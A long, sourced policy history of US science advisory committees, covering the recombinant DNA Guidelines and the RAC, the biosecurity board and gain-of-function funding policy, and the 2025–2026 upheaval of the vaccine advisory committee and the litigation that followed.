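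The RAC held its first meeting the day after the conference. Talbot (1983) recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* how the committee, then made up of 14 scientists, adopted draft guidelines in December 1975. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, took the draft to a public meeting in February 1976, sent questions back to the RAC in April and issued the NIH Guidelines in June. They prohibited some experiments and specified the physical and biological containment required for each kind they permitted. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, which resembled an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, in which scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

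The advice clearly influenced NIH, which set up the committee the scientists had asked for and then adopted the approach they had agreed on at Asilomar. But the agency and most of its advisers wanted the research to continue under common rules, so the case is a poor guide to whether advisers can persuade a regulator that wants to do something else.

### Compliance as a condition of funding

Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations because he could revise them more easily and scientists would accept them more readily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Scientists had to comply because they depended on grants. If an institution received NIH money for recombinant DNA research, the Guidelines covered all such research there, including projects that NIH did not fund. The National Science Foundation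 and the Department of Agriculture, the other main federal funders, adopted the same rules.

Each institution had a biosafety committee that oversaw its experiments. Some experiments also needed NIH's approval. The RAC reviewed these proposals and made recommendations, but an NIH official made the final decision. The RAC therefore remained an advisory body, even though researchers had to follow the rules it had drafted.

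The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (October 1977) reported that scientists at the University of California had admitted breaking the rules. The best-documented punishment is that of Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the university's Los Angeles campus (UCLA). The facts come from the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), a ruling on Cline's appeal against the loss of a federal grant.

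In May 1979 Cline asked a UCLA committee to approve an experiment inserting new genes into the blood-forming cells of patients with sickle cell disease. In July 1980, still without an answer, he treated two women, one in Israel and one in Italy, for beta-thalassaemia, another inherited blood disease. An Israeli committee had approved a plan that did not involve recombinant DNA, after checking with UCLA and NIH whether the Guidelines applied to it. Cline used recombinant genes anyway, and told the Israeli doctors only after he returned home. UCLA's committee then rejected his original proposal because it wanted more experiments on mice first.

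UCLA asked Cline to step aside as head of his division while it investigated (The Harvard Crimson, *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist*, 1980). An NIH committee found that he had violated both the Guidelines and the federal rules protecting human subjects. It recommended that he obtain NIH's approval before starting any new human study or any recombinant DNA project covered by the Guidelines, and it let the NIH institutes that funded him decide whether to continue his grants. One institute's advisory council recommended stopping a grant, and in January 1982 NIH withheld $162,283. The appeals board upheld the decision that August.

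Some later accounts exaggerate the penalty. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) says NIH barred Cline from funding, but the appeals decision records one withheld grant and conditions on the others. The grant he lost was for research on mice, and he had used non-federal money to treat the patients abroad. NIH could punish him because he depended on it for other work. The threat of losing a grant may deter researchers, but it can't stop one who decides to take the risk, and NIH didn't penalize Cline until 18 months after he had treated the patients.

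### Loosening the rules

The RAC began drafting looser rules in the spring of 1977, less than a year after NIH issued the first ones. That June, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. After two rounds of public comment and a hearing, NIH issued revised Guidelines in December 1978. The revision lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least risky ones.

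The revision also created a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose one, and NIH would publish the proposal for comment at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee would debate it in public and vote, and an NIH official would then publish a decision. NIH changed the Guidelines about every three months over the next few years, exempting many more experiments. Such frequent changes would have been much harder if Congress had written the containment levels into law. Even so, 18 months passed between the Falmouth workshop and the first revision, during which researchers worked under restrictions that many experts already considered excessive.

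By 1983 scientists had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported that no hazard had come to light. This record alone does not prove that the original precautions were unnecessary, because laboratories had been following them. The Falmouth finding is better evidence because it addressed whether the bacteria could cause disease at all. The good safety record also continued after NIH relaxed the rules. According to the National Library of Medicine, three decades of research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic pathogen.

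### The committee's decline

As worries about laboratory accidents faded, the RAC took on a new subject. A presidential commission's 1982 report on human genetic engineering, *Splicing Life*, suggested that the committee review experiments that put new DNA into people, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts. The RAC approved its first such trial in 1988. The researchers, who planned to put a marker gene into patients' cells, had been reluctant to provide safety information that the committee wanted. According to *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a memoir by one of the researchers, NIH's director refused to act on a split vote. The team then supplied more data, and in December the RAC voted 13 to 0 in favour, with one abstention. The director did not have to wait for near-unanimity, but by waiting he gave the committee's doubters enough power to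 get more evidence from the researchers.

The FDA was also regulating gene therapy, and in 1995 it agreed with NIH to take over the review of trials. The two agencies would jointly choose which trials the RAC should discuss in public. NIH's director proposed abolishing the committee in 1996. It survived, but from 1997 only the FDA could approve a trial.

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with the metabolic disorder ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Ocular Gene Delivery Landscape* attributes his death to a massive immune response. Investigators found several failures of oversight, and in 2000 NIH required the RAC to review trials before local committees did, so that those committees could consider its views. The RAC did not regain the role in approving trials that it had lost two years before Gelsinger's death,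 but the timing does not prove that a stronger committee would have saved him.

NIH later asked the Institute of Medicine whether the RAC still needed to review individual trials. Lawrence Gostin, who chaired the inquiry in 2013, describes its conclusions in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026). The inquiry found that much gene therapy was no longer novel and that other regulators could ensure its safety. It recommended that the RAC review only truly novel trials.

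In 2016 NIH adopted the Institute of Medicine's advice to limit public review by the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) to the most novel gene therapy trials. According to NIH, the RAC had previously reviewed about 20 per cent of trials in public, but only 1 per cent met the new criteria. In April 2019 NIH went further than the Institute had advised and ended case-by-case review altogether, saying that this duplicated the work of the FDA and local committees. NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and asked it to advise on emerging biotechnologies in general. Its members learned in May 2025 that the government was closing it, and they met for the last time that September.

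The Guidelines are still in force, but NIH plans to replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards, not just those involving recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, and reduce the requirements for low-risk research. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026.

### Self-regulation, ethics and private companies

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected early on that NIH had a conflict of interest because it would regulate research it also funded. The scientists had a similar conflict because they were helping to write the rules for their own field. Berg seems to have chosen most of the Asilomar participants himself, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's main legacy was this model of scientific self-regulation rather than any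 specific rule. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) adds that the scientists publicly announced their own restraint before anyone could impose it.

Defenders can reply that the process became more open. NIH added a bioethicist and a professor of government to the RAC in 1976, at the committee's suggestion. In 1978 it expanded the committee to 25 voting members and reserved at least six places for people with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment. Each local biosafety committee also had to include two people from outside the institution. Fredrickson accepted more lay members reluctantly but later supported the change, partly because they helped calm the political dispute.

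A review in Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers better evidence that the scientists had not simply written lenient rules for themselves. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT while a local board studied the subject. The board's members included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The evidence is limited because the board had the scientists' text to start from.

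The original rules were also stricter than later evidence justified, which is hard to explain if the scientists wanted only to make their work easier. But strict rules could protect them from outside control. *Pathogen Security* praises scientists for avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first, while a critic of self-regulation might object that they avoided it. The Guidelines were probably not the only reason legislation failed, because members of Congress disagreed about what a law should contain. They introduced 16 bills in 1977 alone, and none reached the floor of either house.

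Critics also object to what the scientists left out. Shobita Parthasarathy, quoted in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, argues that the conference reinforced the idea that physical risks should be the main concern and that only scientific experts should guide regulation. Leon Kass had already raised ethical questions in 1971, when he called for political control of research and warned that genetic engineering could dehumanise people, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Berg had also arranged for an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, to discuss social and ethical questions.

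The narrow agenda was practical, because scientists could agree on laboratory precautions within days but would probably not have settled the ethics of altering human genes. The RAC also took up some of those ethical questions later, when it began to review human trials. This second defense of the narrow agenda has weakened since 2019. Finch and Gostin point out that the FDA has no power to consider concerns about values and that local committees have limited capacity to do so.

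The organisers left out biological weapons because the treaty banning them seemed to have largely resolved the matter, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The treaty took effect a month after the conference. It does not fully justify the omission, because airtight cabinets can prevent accidents but not deliberate misuse by the people working at them. The question of misuse returned decades later, when a different US advisory board considered research on dangerous pathogens.

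The Guidelines' clearest weakness was that they did not bind companies without federal grants. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to close this gap, but Congress never passed one. NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily, and 51 had registered their biosafety committees with it by 1983. Some also asked for NIH's approval before producing insulin, growth hormone and other products on a large scale. The figure of 51 is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many companies were doing recombinant DNA work. The companies that registered may also have been the most careful.

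Local governments filled part of the gap. New York State, Maryland and several towns and cities, including Princeton and Berkeley, made the Guidelines mandatory. In the Boston area, biotechnology companies and their investors welcomed local rules because they made regulation predictable, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*. The number of local laws there kept growing even as fears about the research faded. But companies elsewhere could still choose whether to comply. The US government's new policy on screening synthetic DNA orders has the same limitation, since it covers only federally funded researchers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress would have to extend it to everyone else.

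## The US biosecurity board and research on dangerous viruses

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on laboratory safety and on the deliberate misuse of biological research, a danger that the organisers of Asilomar left out. It normally comments on policies rather than individual experiments, unlike the committee that drafted NIH's rules on gene splicing. The government turned most of the board's main recommendations into policy, but usually after an accident, a public dispute or a pandemic. The government also twice stopped funding research on dangerous viruses without a recommendation from the board to do so.

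### A board that works on request

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose methods or results someone could also use to do harm. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* defines gain-of-function research as research on infectious agents or toxins that scientists have altered to cause disease more readily, spread more easily or infect new hosts.

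After the anthrax attacks of 2001, officials worried that terrorists could use published biology as instructions. A 2004 report from the National Academies called for a federal advisory group, and the board first met in June 2005. The fullest account of what followed is Wolinetz's (2024) Senate testimony, in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*. Wolinetz used to run the NIH office that administers the board, so she knows the process well but has some reason to defend it.

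The board's charter, in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, makes the board an adviser to the health secretary, the director of NIH and other federal departments. The secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and picks the chair. The board takes up issues "at the request of the United States Government", usually through a written list of questions. As at other American panels, a federal officer oversees the meetings. This board's officer is an NIH employee, and the board cannot meet unless that person calls or approves the meeting. Members can speak to the press as individuals at any time, but they can adopt formal advice only at a meeting that NIH has agreed to hold.

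NIH also pays for much of this research. The board's charter budgets about $147,000 a year and a fifth of one employee's time.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and at Erasmus University in the Netherlands, prepared papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses they had altered to pass between mammals. The government asked the board to read both papers before publication. Late that year the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. Wolinetz calls the recommendation unprecedented. The health department agreed and passed the request to the journals in December, although it had no power to enforce it.

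In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed itself. It voted for full publication of both, unanimously for the Wisconsin paper and by twelve to six for the Dutch one. The government accepted this advice too, and both papers had been published by the end of June.

The board said it changed its position because the revised papers did not seem to give immediate help to anyone planning an attack. It also had practical reasons. Wolinetz explains that restricting a paper is difficult because other scientists need the methods to check the results, open-records laws may force their release, and research that its authors don't intend to publish freely can lose its exemption from export controls. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing the Dutch paper, gave a different explanation in a letter to NIH after the meeting, complaining that officials had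 chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication.

The government agreed with the board within weeks both times, even though the second recommendation reversed the first. The 2011 advice probably made a difference, because the journals held back papers they would otherwise have been free to print. The effect of the reversal is harder to judge, because by then the authors, many other scientists and probably NIH wanted a way to publish.

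The dispute also ended a long wait for general rules on dual-use research. The board had proposed an oversight system in 2007, and the government issued a policy based largely on it in March 2012, in the middle of the controversy. Wolinetz attributes much of the delay to scientific disagreement over how to define the risky studies without including many harmless ones. The agencies settled on a narrow compromise that covered seven kinds of experiment with 15 pathogens and toxins, all already under strict security controls.

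Bird flu researchers, who had voluntarily stopped their work, resumed it in January 2013. In February 2013, the government published two more documents on risky research, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. That year the health department began reviewing certain H5N1 proposals before funding them.

### The pause of October 2014

The board held no public meetings for almost two years after November 2012. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had a series of safety failures. One laboratory may have exposed its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus on the NIH campus. That July, NIH ended the terms of eleven of the board's original members. Many had served since 2005 and were due to be replaced, but the board lost several of the people who had argued over the bird flu papers just as the subject was coming up again.

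On 16 October 2014 the government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It allowed exceptions for urgent public health needs, and some early MERS studies in animals went ahead. The board met six days later. The White House had already decided to stop the work, and it asked the board how to evaluate such research in future.

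The accidents involved ordinary handling of known pathogens and had little to do with gain-of-function research. Better laboratory practice would have been the obvious remedy. But the accidents made it harder for officials to argue that a laboratory could safely contain a more dangerous virus. The bird flu dispute had mostly been about whether to publish the research, and in 2014 the debate moved to whether scientists should do such experiments at all.

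### From the 2016 report to the 2017 policy

The government now wanted advice and gave the board the resources to produce it. The board held six public meetings between October 2014 and May 2016. It could draw on two National Academies symposia, an ethical analysis and a risk assessment of about 1,100 pages by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

In May 2016 the board recommended that a small class of studies, which it called "gain of function research of concern", get extra review before any decision on funding. The White House issued guidance based on the board's report on 9 January 2017, eleven days before a change of president. The health department turned the guidance into a working procedure on 19 December 2017. On the same day, NIH lifted the funding pause, which had lasted more than three years.

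This is the clearest case of the board's influence on what a policy contained. Officials asked for a method of review, the board designed one, and the government adopted its main idea. Officials changed some of the design and dropped the term "gain of function", which virologists had criticised because it describes much routine microbiology. The health department had been reviewing H5N1 proposals since 2013, so it would probably have set up some kind of review even without the board. The board added a wider scope and a compromise between the scientists who wanted a ban and those who saw no need for more oversight.

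The new procedure drew reviewers from fields such as security, public health and infectious disease, but by early 2023 they had considered only about three projects. Few scientists may have proposed work that needed review, perhaps because the review put them off. The board itself found that the policy could overlook some research on pathogens with enhanced potential to cause a pandemic, and that it gave researchers and their institutions too small a role in identifying such work (NSABB, 2023).

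The reviews were also secret, because funding agencies keep grant applications confidential until they make an award. In 2019 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby criticized this secrecy in the *Washington Post*. The Trump administration responded by asking the board to look at transparency. The board met in January 2020, for the first time in more than two and a half years.

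### The pandemic and the 2024 policy

Covid-19 stopped that work almost immediately because many members had to respond to the pandemic. The board met again in February 2022 (NSABB, 2022). By then, people were arguing heatedly in public over whether the virus had come from an animal market or a laboratory in Wuhan, and the government had widened its questions.

The board's September 2022 draft proposed covering more than the most lethal pathogens. Covid kills a small share of the people it infects, but, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out, it spreads so easily that it caused a global disaster. A rule limited mainly to viruses with high fatality rates could have excluded a virus like it.

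Lipsitch said the draft "makes some important advances and leaves a lot of things unaddressed". One gap was research without federal money. Boston University officials said the rules did not apply to a disputed study there because it received no federal money, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

Many virologists thought the board's proposals went too far. Rasmussen, Gronvall and colleagues (2024) argued that the proposals were unworkable, would not make research safer and would slow preparation for the next pandemic. Virologists would have to follow the rules, so they had an interest in lighter ones, but they also knew better than most how many routine experiments a broad definition could cover.

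The board approved its recommendations in January 2023, and the White House published a new policy a little over 15 months later, on 6 May 2024. The policy merged the rules on dual-use research with those on potential pandemic pathogens and extended them to many more biological agents, including pathogens that threaten crops and livestock. It was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), so the virologists' objections may have had some effect. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects. Others had wanted an independent body, rather than the funding agencies, to make decisions about such projects.

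Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of research universities, warned of "substantial new burdens". On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order calling for the policy's replacement.

### What replaced it

The order halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. NIH said it would end funding for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend funding for the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. Scientists complained that the order was vague enough to cover low-risk studies. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, cautiously supported it.

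The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, which meant early September 2025. They published it more than ten months late, as the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. The policy sorts federally funded work with biological agents into two main groups:

- **Dangerous gain-of-function research** seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, and could seriously harm society. Federal agencies may not fund it.
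- **Potential dangerous gain-of-function research** could lead to one of those outcomes. Agencies may fund it only after a new review body has examined it to make sure that it does not belong in the prohibited group.

The policy also bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

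Much of the policy's effect depends on how reviewers interpret "substantial risk" and serious harm to society. Lipsitch thought the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that stopping such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

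Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance to institutions, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days for guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a bulletin for its researchers, still listed NIH's guidance as something to watch for. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that research NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stays paused until the guidance arrives. Some projects had therefore been paused for about a year and a half. The delay hurt the researchers because the order had changed the default from funding to no funding.

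The policy does not mention the NSABB. Its new review body will make a recommendation on each proposal, normally within 90 days, whereas the NSABB was never set up to review proposals individually. The new body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report. These rules partly answer the complaints about secrecy. But the policy calls the new body an "independent third-party" body even though the agencies that fund the research will create it and government officials will sit on it.

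The board has dwindled even though Congress requires it by statute, which gives it more formal protection than most American panels have. NIH lists five voting members out of a possible 25, alongside eleven non-voting officials, and no meeting since 21 November 2024. The board's last listed charter, from April 2024, was due for renewal in April 2026.

The board's last assignment was to find ways to reduce the risk that computer models, including AI tools for biological design, could help someone create a dangerous pathogen. NIH still describes this as current work. The 2026 policy has a group of officials convened by the White House monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Unlike a federal advisory committee, such a group does not normally have to meet in public.

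### Did events set the timing?

| Subject | Board's advice | Government's response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers | Late 2011: withhold details; March 2012: publish in full | Agreed both times | Weeks |
| Funding pause | None beforehand | October 2014: paused funding | The action came first |
| Review before funding | May 2016: review a small class of studies | January 2017: guidance; December 2017: working procedure | 8 months; 19 months |
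| Wider oversight | January 2023: cover more pathogens | May 2024: new policy, replaced before it had settled in | 15 months |

One explanation of this record is that accidents and political events determined when the government acted, while the board supplied much of the content of its policies. The best evidence is that the 2007 proposal became policy only when the bird flu papers made headlines. Major policy changes also followed the 2014 laboratory accidents and the pandemic. Wolinetz partly agrees, telling the Senate that each policy was a reaction to the threat that seemed most obvious at the time, but adds that officials did not rush any of them.

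An event can give officials a reason to spend time on a subject they could otherwise leave alone, even if it isn't closely related to the advice. The discovery of mislaid smallpox vials led to a review of flu experiments, and the government tightened the rules for laboratories after Covid although nobody had established that the virus came from one. A board can have a great deal of influence at such a moment if it already has a worked-out proposal. If it starts work only afterwards, it may take years, as it did between 2014 and 2017.

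But Covid also delayed the board's advice by interrupting its review for two years, before it added to the pressure for new rules. The pattern also depends partly on which events one counts. Something alarming happens in biology in most years, so almost any policy will follow some accident or outbreak.

The board's contribution to the content of the policy has outlasted its own standing, though that content now serves a very different purpose. The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy closely match the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy, which resembled lists drawn up by the National Academies and the board. The 2012 policy used its list to decide which projects needed a closer look, and Wolinetz says it was not designed to stop experiments. The 2026 policy uses nearly the same list to define what the government will not fund.

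### Could the board press a matter?

Another explanation is that the board could not push the government because it relied on the government for its questions, members and meetings. The meeting record gives this some support. Under its charter, the board was expected to meet about three times a year, but NIH lists 28 meetings in the nineteen years from June 2005 to November 2024, about one and a half a year. (The list omits at least the closed session on the bird flu papers.) The board met six times in 20 months when the White House wanted a report. It did not meet between May 2017 and January 2020, while the new review procedure was operating in secret.

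The board took up transparency only after two outsiders raised it in a newspaper article. Members may have shared their concern or may have thought the matter settled in 2016, but either way they had no formal means of reopening it themselves. The gap from 2020 to 2022 is weaker evidence of dependence, because members had good reason to work on the pandemic.

The board depended on its sponsor but still gave it unwelcome advice once it had a question to answer. In 2011 it asked journals to censor work that NIH had paid for, and in 2023 it told the health department that the department's review procedure could miss dangerous research. The main evidence that officials steered an answer is Osterholm's complaint about the March 2012 meeting, but he was a board member on the losing side, and six members still voted against publishing the Dutch paper.

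The two explanations are compatible. The board had to wait for a request, and officials mostly made requests when something had gone wrong, so events determined when it could give advice. A board that could choose its own subjects might have brought up the secrecy of the reviews in 2018, though the government could still have ignored it. Scientific disagreement would also have slowed any board. Wolinetz describes a "striking lack of consensus" among experts about the risks and benefits of this research, and warns against giving a vocal minority too much weight. Critics such as Lipsitch would answer that they were once such a minority, and that the government has since moved much of the way towards their position.

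## US vaccine advisers: a panel replaced by the minister it advises

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on who should get which vaccines and when. Its advice has more practical force than advice from the biosecurity board or the FDA's committees, because laws on insurance and public health programmes refer to it. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and began replacing them. A court blocked 13 of his appointees in March 2026, and the committee has not met since.

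### What a recommendation sets off

Once the FDA has approved a vaccine, ACIP considers who should receive it, and it can be more cautious than the FDA. CSPI (2025), a consumer group, notes that ACIP had not recommended the FDA-approved meningitis B vaccine for everyone.

ACIP dates from 1964. Its working groups review the evidence and draft proposals, which the full committee debates in public. Members weigh benefits, harms, cost, fairness and practicality, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). They then vote, and the director of the CDC decides whether to adopt the recommendation.

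If the director agrees, private insurers have to cover the vaccine without charging the patient, as CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* explains. Since 1993 ACIP has also had the authority to determine which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children programme covers, so there it comes close to making the decision itself. CSPI says the programme supplies more than half of American children. Many states also base their vaccine policies on ACIP's recommendations.

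The type of recommendation can also affect whether people get vaccinated. *Request for Information* (2026), a notice from Kennedy's department, HHS, explains that under a routine recommendation "the default decision should be to vaccinate". Under "shared clinical decision-making", doctors and patients discuss each case, and "there is no default". Insurers generally still have to cover a vaccine that ACIP recommends in this weaker form. But a busy doctor may not bring it up, and parents who hear nothing about a vaccine are unlikely to ask for it.

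### How far the CDC followed the committee

For more than 60 years, federal vaccine recommendations normally started with the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. CDC directors nearly always adopted the committee's recommendations. In September 2021, however, CDC director Rochelle Walensky endorsed Covid boosters for workers at high risk of exposure after the committee had voted nine to six against recommending them.

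As at the FDA, this agreement is weak evidence of influence, because CDC scientists help prepare the committee's proposals. The law is better evidence, because a director who wanted to add a vaccine to the children's programme needed the committee's vote, even if the agency's scientists were already convinced.

### Seventeen dismissals

Kennedy has campaigned against vaccines for years, but he promised senators at his confirmation hearing that he would not alter ACIP, according to CIDRAP. His first major change to vaccine advice bypassed the committee. On 27 May 2025 he announced on X that the CDC would stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. The CDC soon published milder advice for children, leaving the choice to families and their doctors.

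On 9 June Kennedy removed all 17 members of the committee and quickly named eight replacements. Axios' *RFK Jr. blows up America's vaccine policy* (2025) reported that some of the new members had expressed anti-vaccine views. Georgetown CCF (2025), a university centre that studies children's health policy, called the dismissals unprecedented but within the secretary's powers.

Kennedy said his shake-up would restore trust in federal health agencies, according to Healthbeat's *Kennedy’s take on vaccine science fractures cohesive national public health strategies* (2025). He also accused the old committee of persistent conflicts of interest and of acting as a rubber stamp for vaccines.

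Conflicts of interest are a reasonable concern, since Moffitt's study of FDA panels linked them to more safety problems after approval. They would justify removing only the members who had them, but Kennedy removed everyone. The meningitis B example counts against the charge of rubber-stamping, because the committee recommended less than the FDA's approval allowed. Healthbeat reported that September that the upheaval had shaken many states' trust in the CDC.

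### The new committee's votes

The table lists the main changes to vaccine recommendations under Kennedy and what happened to them after the March 2026 court order. It draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's account.

| Date | Change | Did ACIP vote for it? | After the court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Covid vaccine: individual decision for children, no guidance for pregnant women | No | In force |
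| June 2025 | New recommendation for clesrovimab, which protects infants against the respiratory virus RSV; advice against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal | Yes | Suspended |
| September 2025 | Covid vaccine: individual decision for adults and children; separate measles and chickenpox injections in place of a combined one for young children | Yes | Suspended |
| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccine: individual decision for babies whose mothers had not tested positive for the virus | Yes | Suspended |
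| January 2026 | Fewer routine vaccines on the childhood schedule | Not as a whole | Suspended |

The new members' record on vaccines was mixed. In June they reaffirmed annual flu vaccination for everyone aged six months and over, and in September they postponed the hepatitis B vote (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). The thimerosal vote had little practical effect because about 95 per cent of American flu shots the previous season came in single-dose syringes, which do not contain the preservative, according to the Associated Press.

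The December vote on hepatitis B had much larger consequences, because the first dose had been routine for newborns. Kevin Ault, a former ACIP member, told CIDRAP that the committee had focused on a single study and ignored dozens of others. Ault is a critic of the new committee, but his complaint is specific and, if correct, serious, because an expert panel adds to a minister's own opinion mainly by reviewing all the relevant studies.

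Kennedy's department adopted the new committee's recommendations, so the agreement rate stayed high. But the rate meant even less than before, because Kennedy had picked the advisers.

The CDC director could have provided an independent check, but the White House fired the director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025. According to PBS, Monarez said Kennedy ousted her over pressure to approve recommendations in advance without scientific evidence. Kennedy disputes this, but if her account is accurate, he wanted to control the decision as well as the advice.

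### A new schedule without a vote

On 5 January 2026 the CDC announced a childhood schedule that cut the number of recommended vaccines from 17 to 11. In an earlier edition of its briefing, the Congressional Research Service counted eight changes. Two repeated the 2025 changes to Covid and hepatitis B vaccination. Federal health officials developed the other six without consulting ACIP.

Oddly, the department bypassed a committee whose members Kennedy had chosen. It may have wanted to act quickly, because ACIP has to examine each vaccine and vote in public, which could have taken several meetings. Officials may also have doubted that the committee would support every cut. The department therefore had no vote by outside experts to cite when it had to defend the schedule in court.

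### The March 2026 ruling

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and other medical and public health groups had already sued. They challenged the new members' qualifications and how Kennedy had appointed them, and argued that some of the new panel's recommendations contradicted the scientific evidence. Several states sued separately over the vaccine changes, according to CIDRAP's *The State of U.S. Vaccine Policy*.

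On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, largely sided with the medical groups. For the duration of the case, he suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members, and every committee vote after 11 June 2025.

Murphy ruled on the appointments under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a balanced membership. He found that Kennedy had ignored this requirement and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people for a committee that is supposed to consist of vaccine experts. He also found that the government's changes to vaccine policy were "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal test for an agency decision that lacks a reasoned basis.

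The order suspended some decisions that had little to do with the dispute, including a vote after 11 June to recommend clesrovimab, another product that protects infants against RSV. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether clesrovimab still has any federal recommendation, and the lack of one could affect insurance coverage. Nirsevimab, an older RSV product for infants, is still on the schedule.

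By contrast, Kennedy's Covid announcement of May 2025 survived because it came before the cut-off date. It is the only major change in the table that remains in force, although the committee never voted on it.

### The appeal

The government took almost two months to appeal. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reported on 2 April that the government was still deciding what to do, and Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026) reported the appeal in May. The department then asked for a faster hearing, and the medical groups objected that it had stalled the case for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

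The appeal covers only the 13 appointments. The government accepted, at least for now, that the January schedule and the committee's votes would remain suspended. This may be a sensible strategy, because if Kennedy can again choose members freely, a new committee can vote for similar changes and the government can say it followed the proper procedure.

Three judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 6 October 2026. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Matthew Zorn, representing the government, asked them to lift the order so that Kennedy could "reconstitute the committee and get it back to work". Zorn argued that the ruling prevented ACIP from meeting because a court might block any new appointments too. Andrew Pincus, representing the medical groups, replied that keeping the 13 members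 off the committee gave the public "important protection".

Some of the judges had doubts about how Murphy had written the order. David Barron, the chief judge, said it did not explain what legal authority Murphy had to block the appointees, or why blocking them was justified. He added that it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address".

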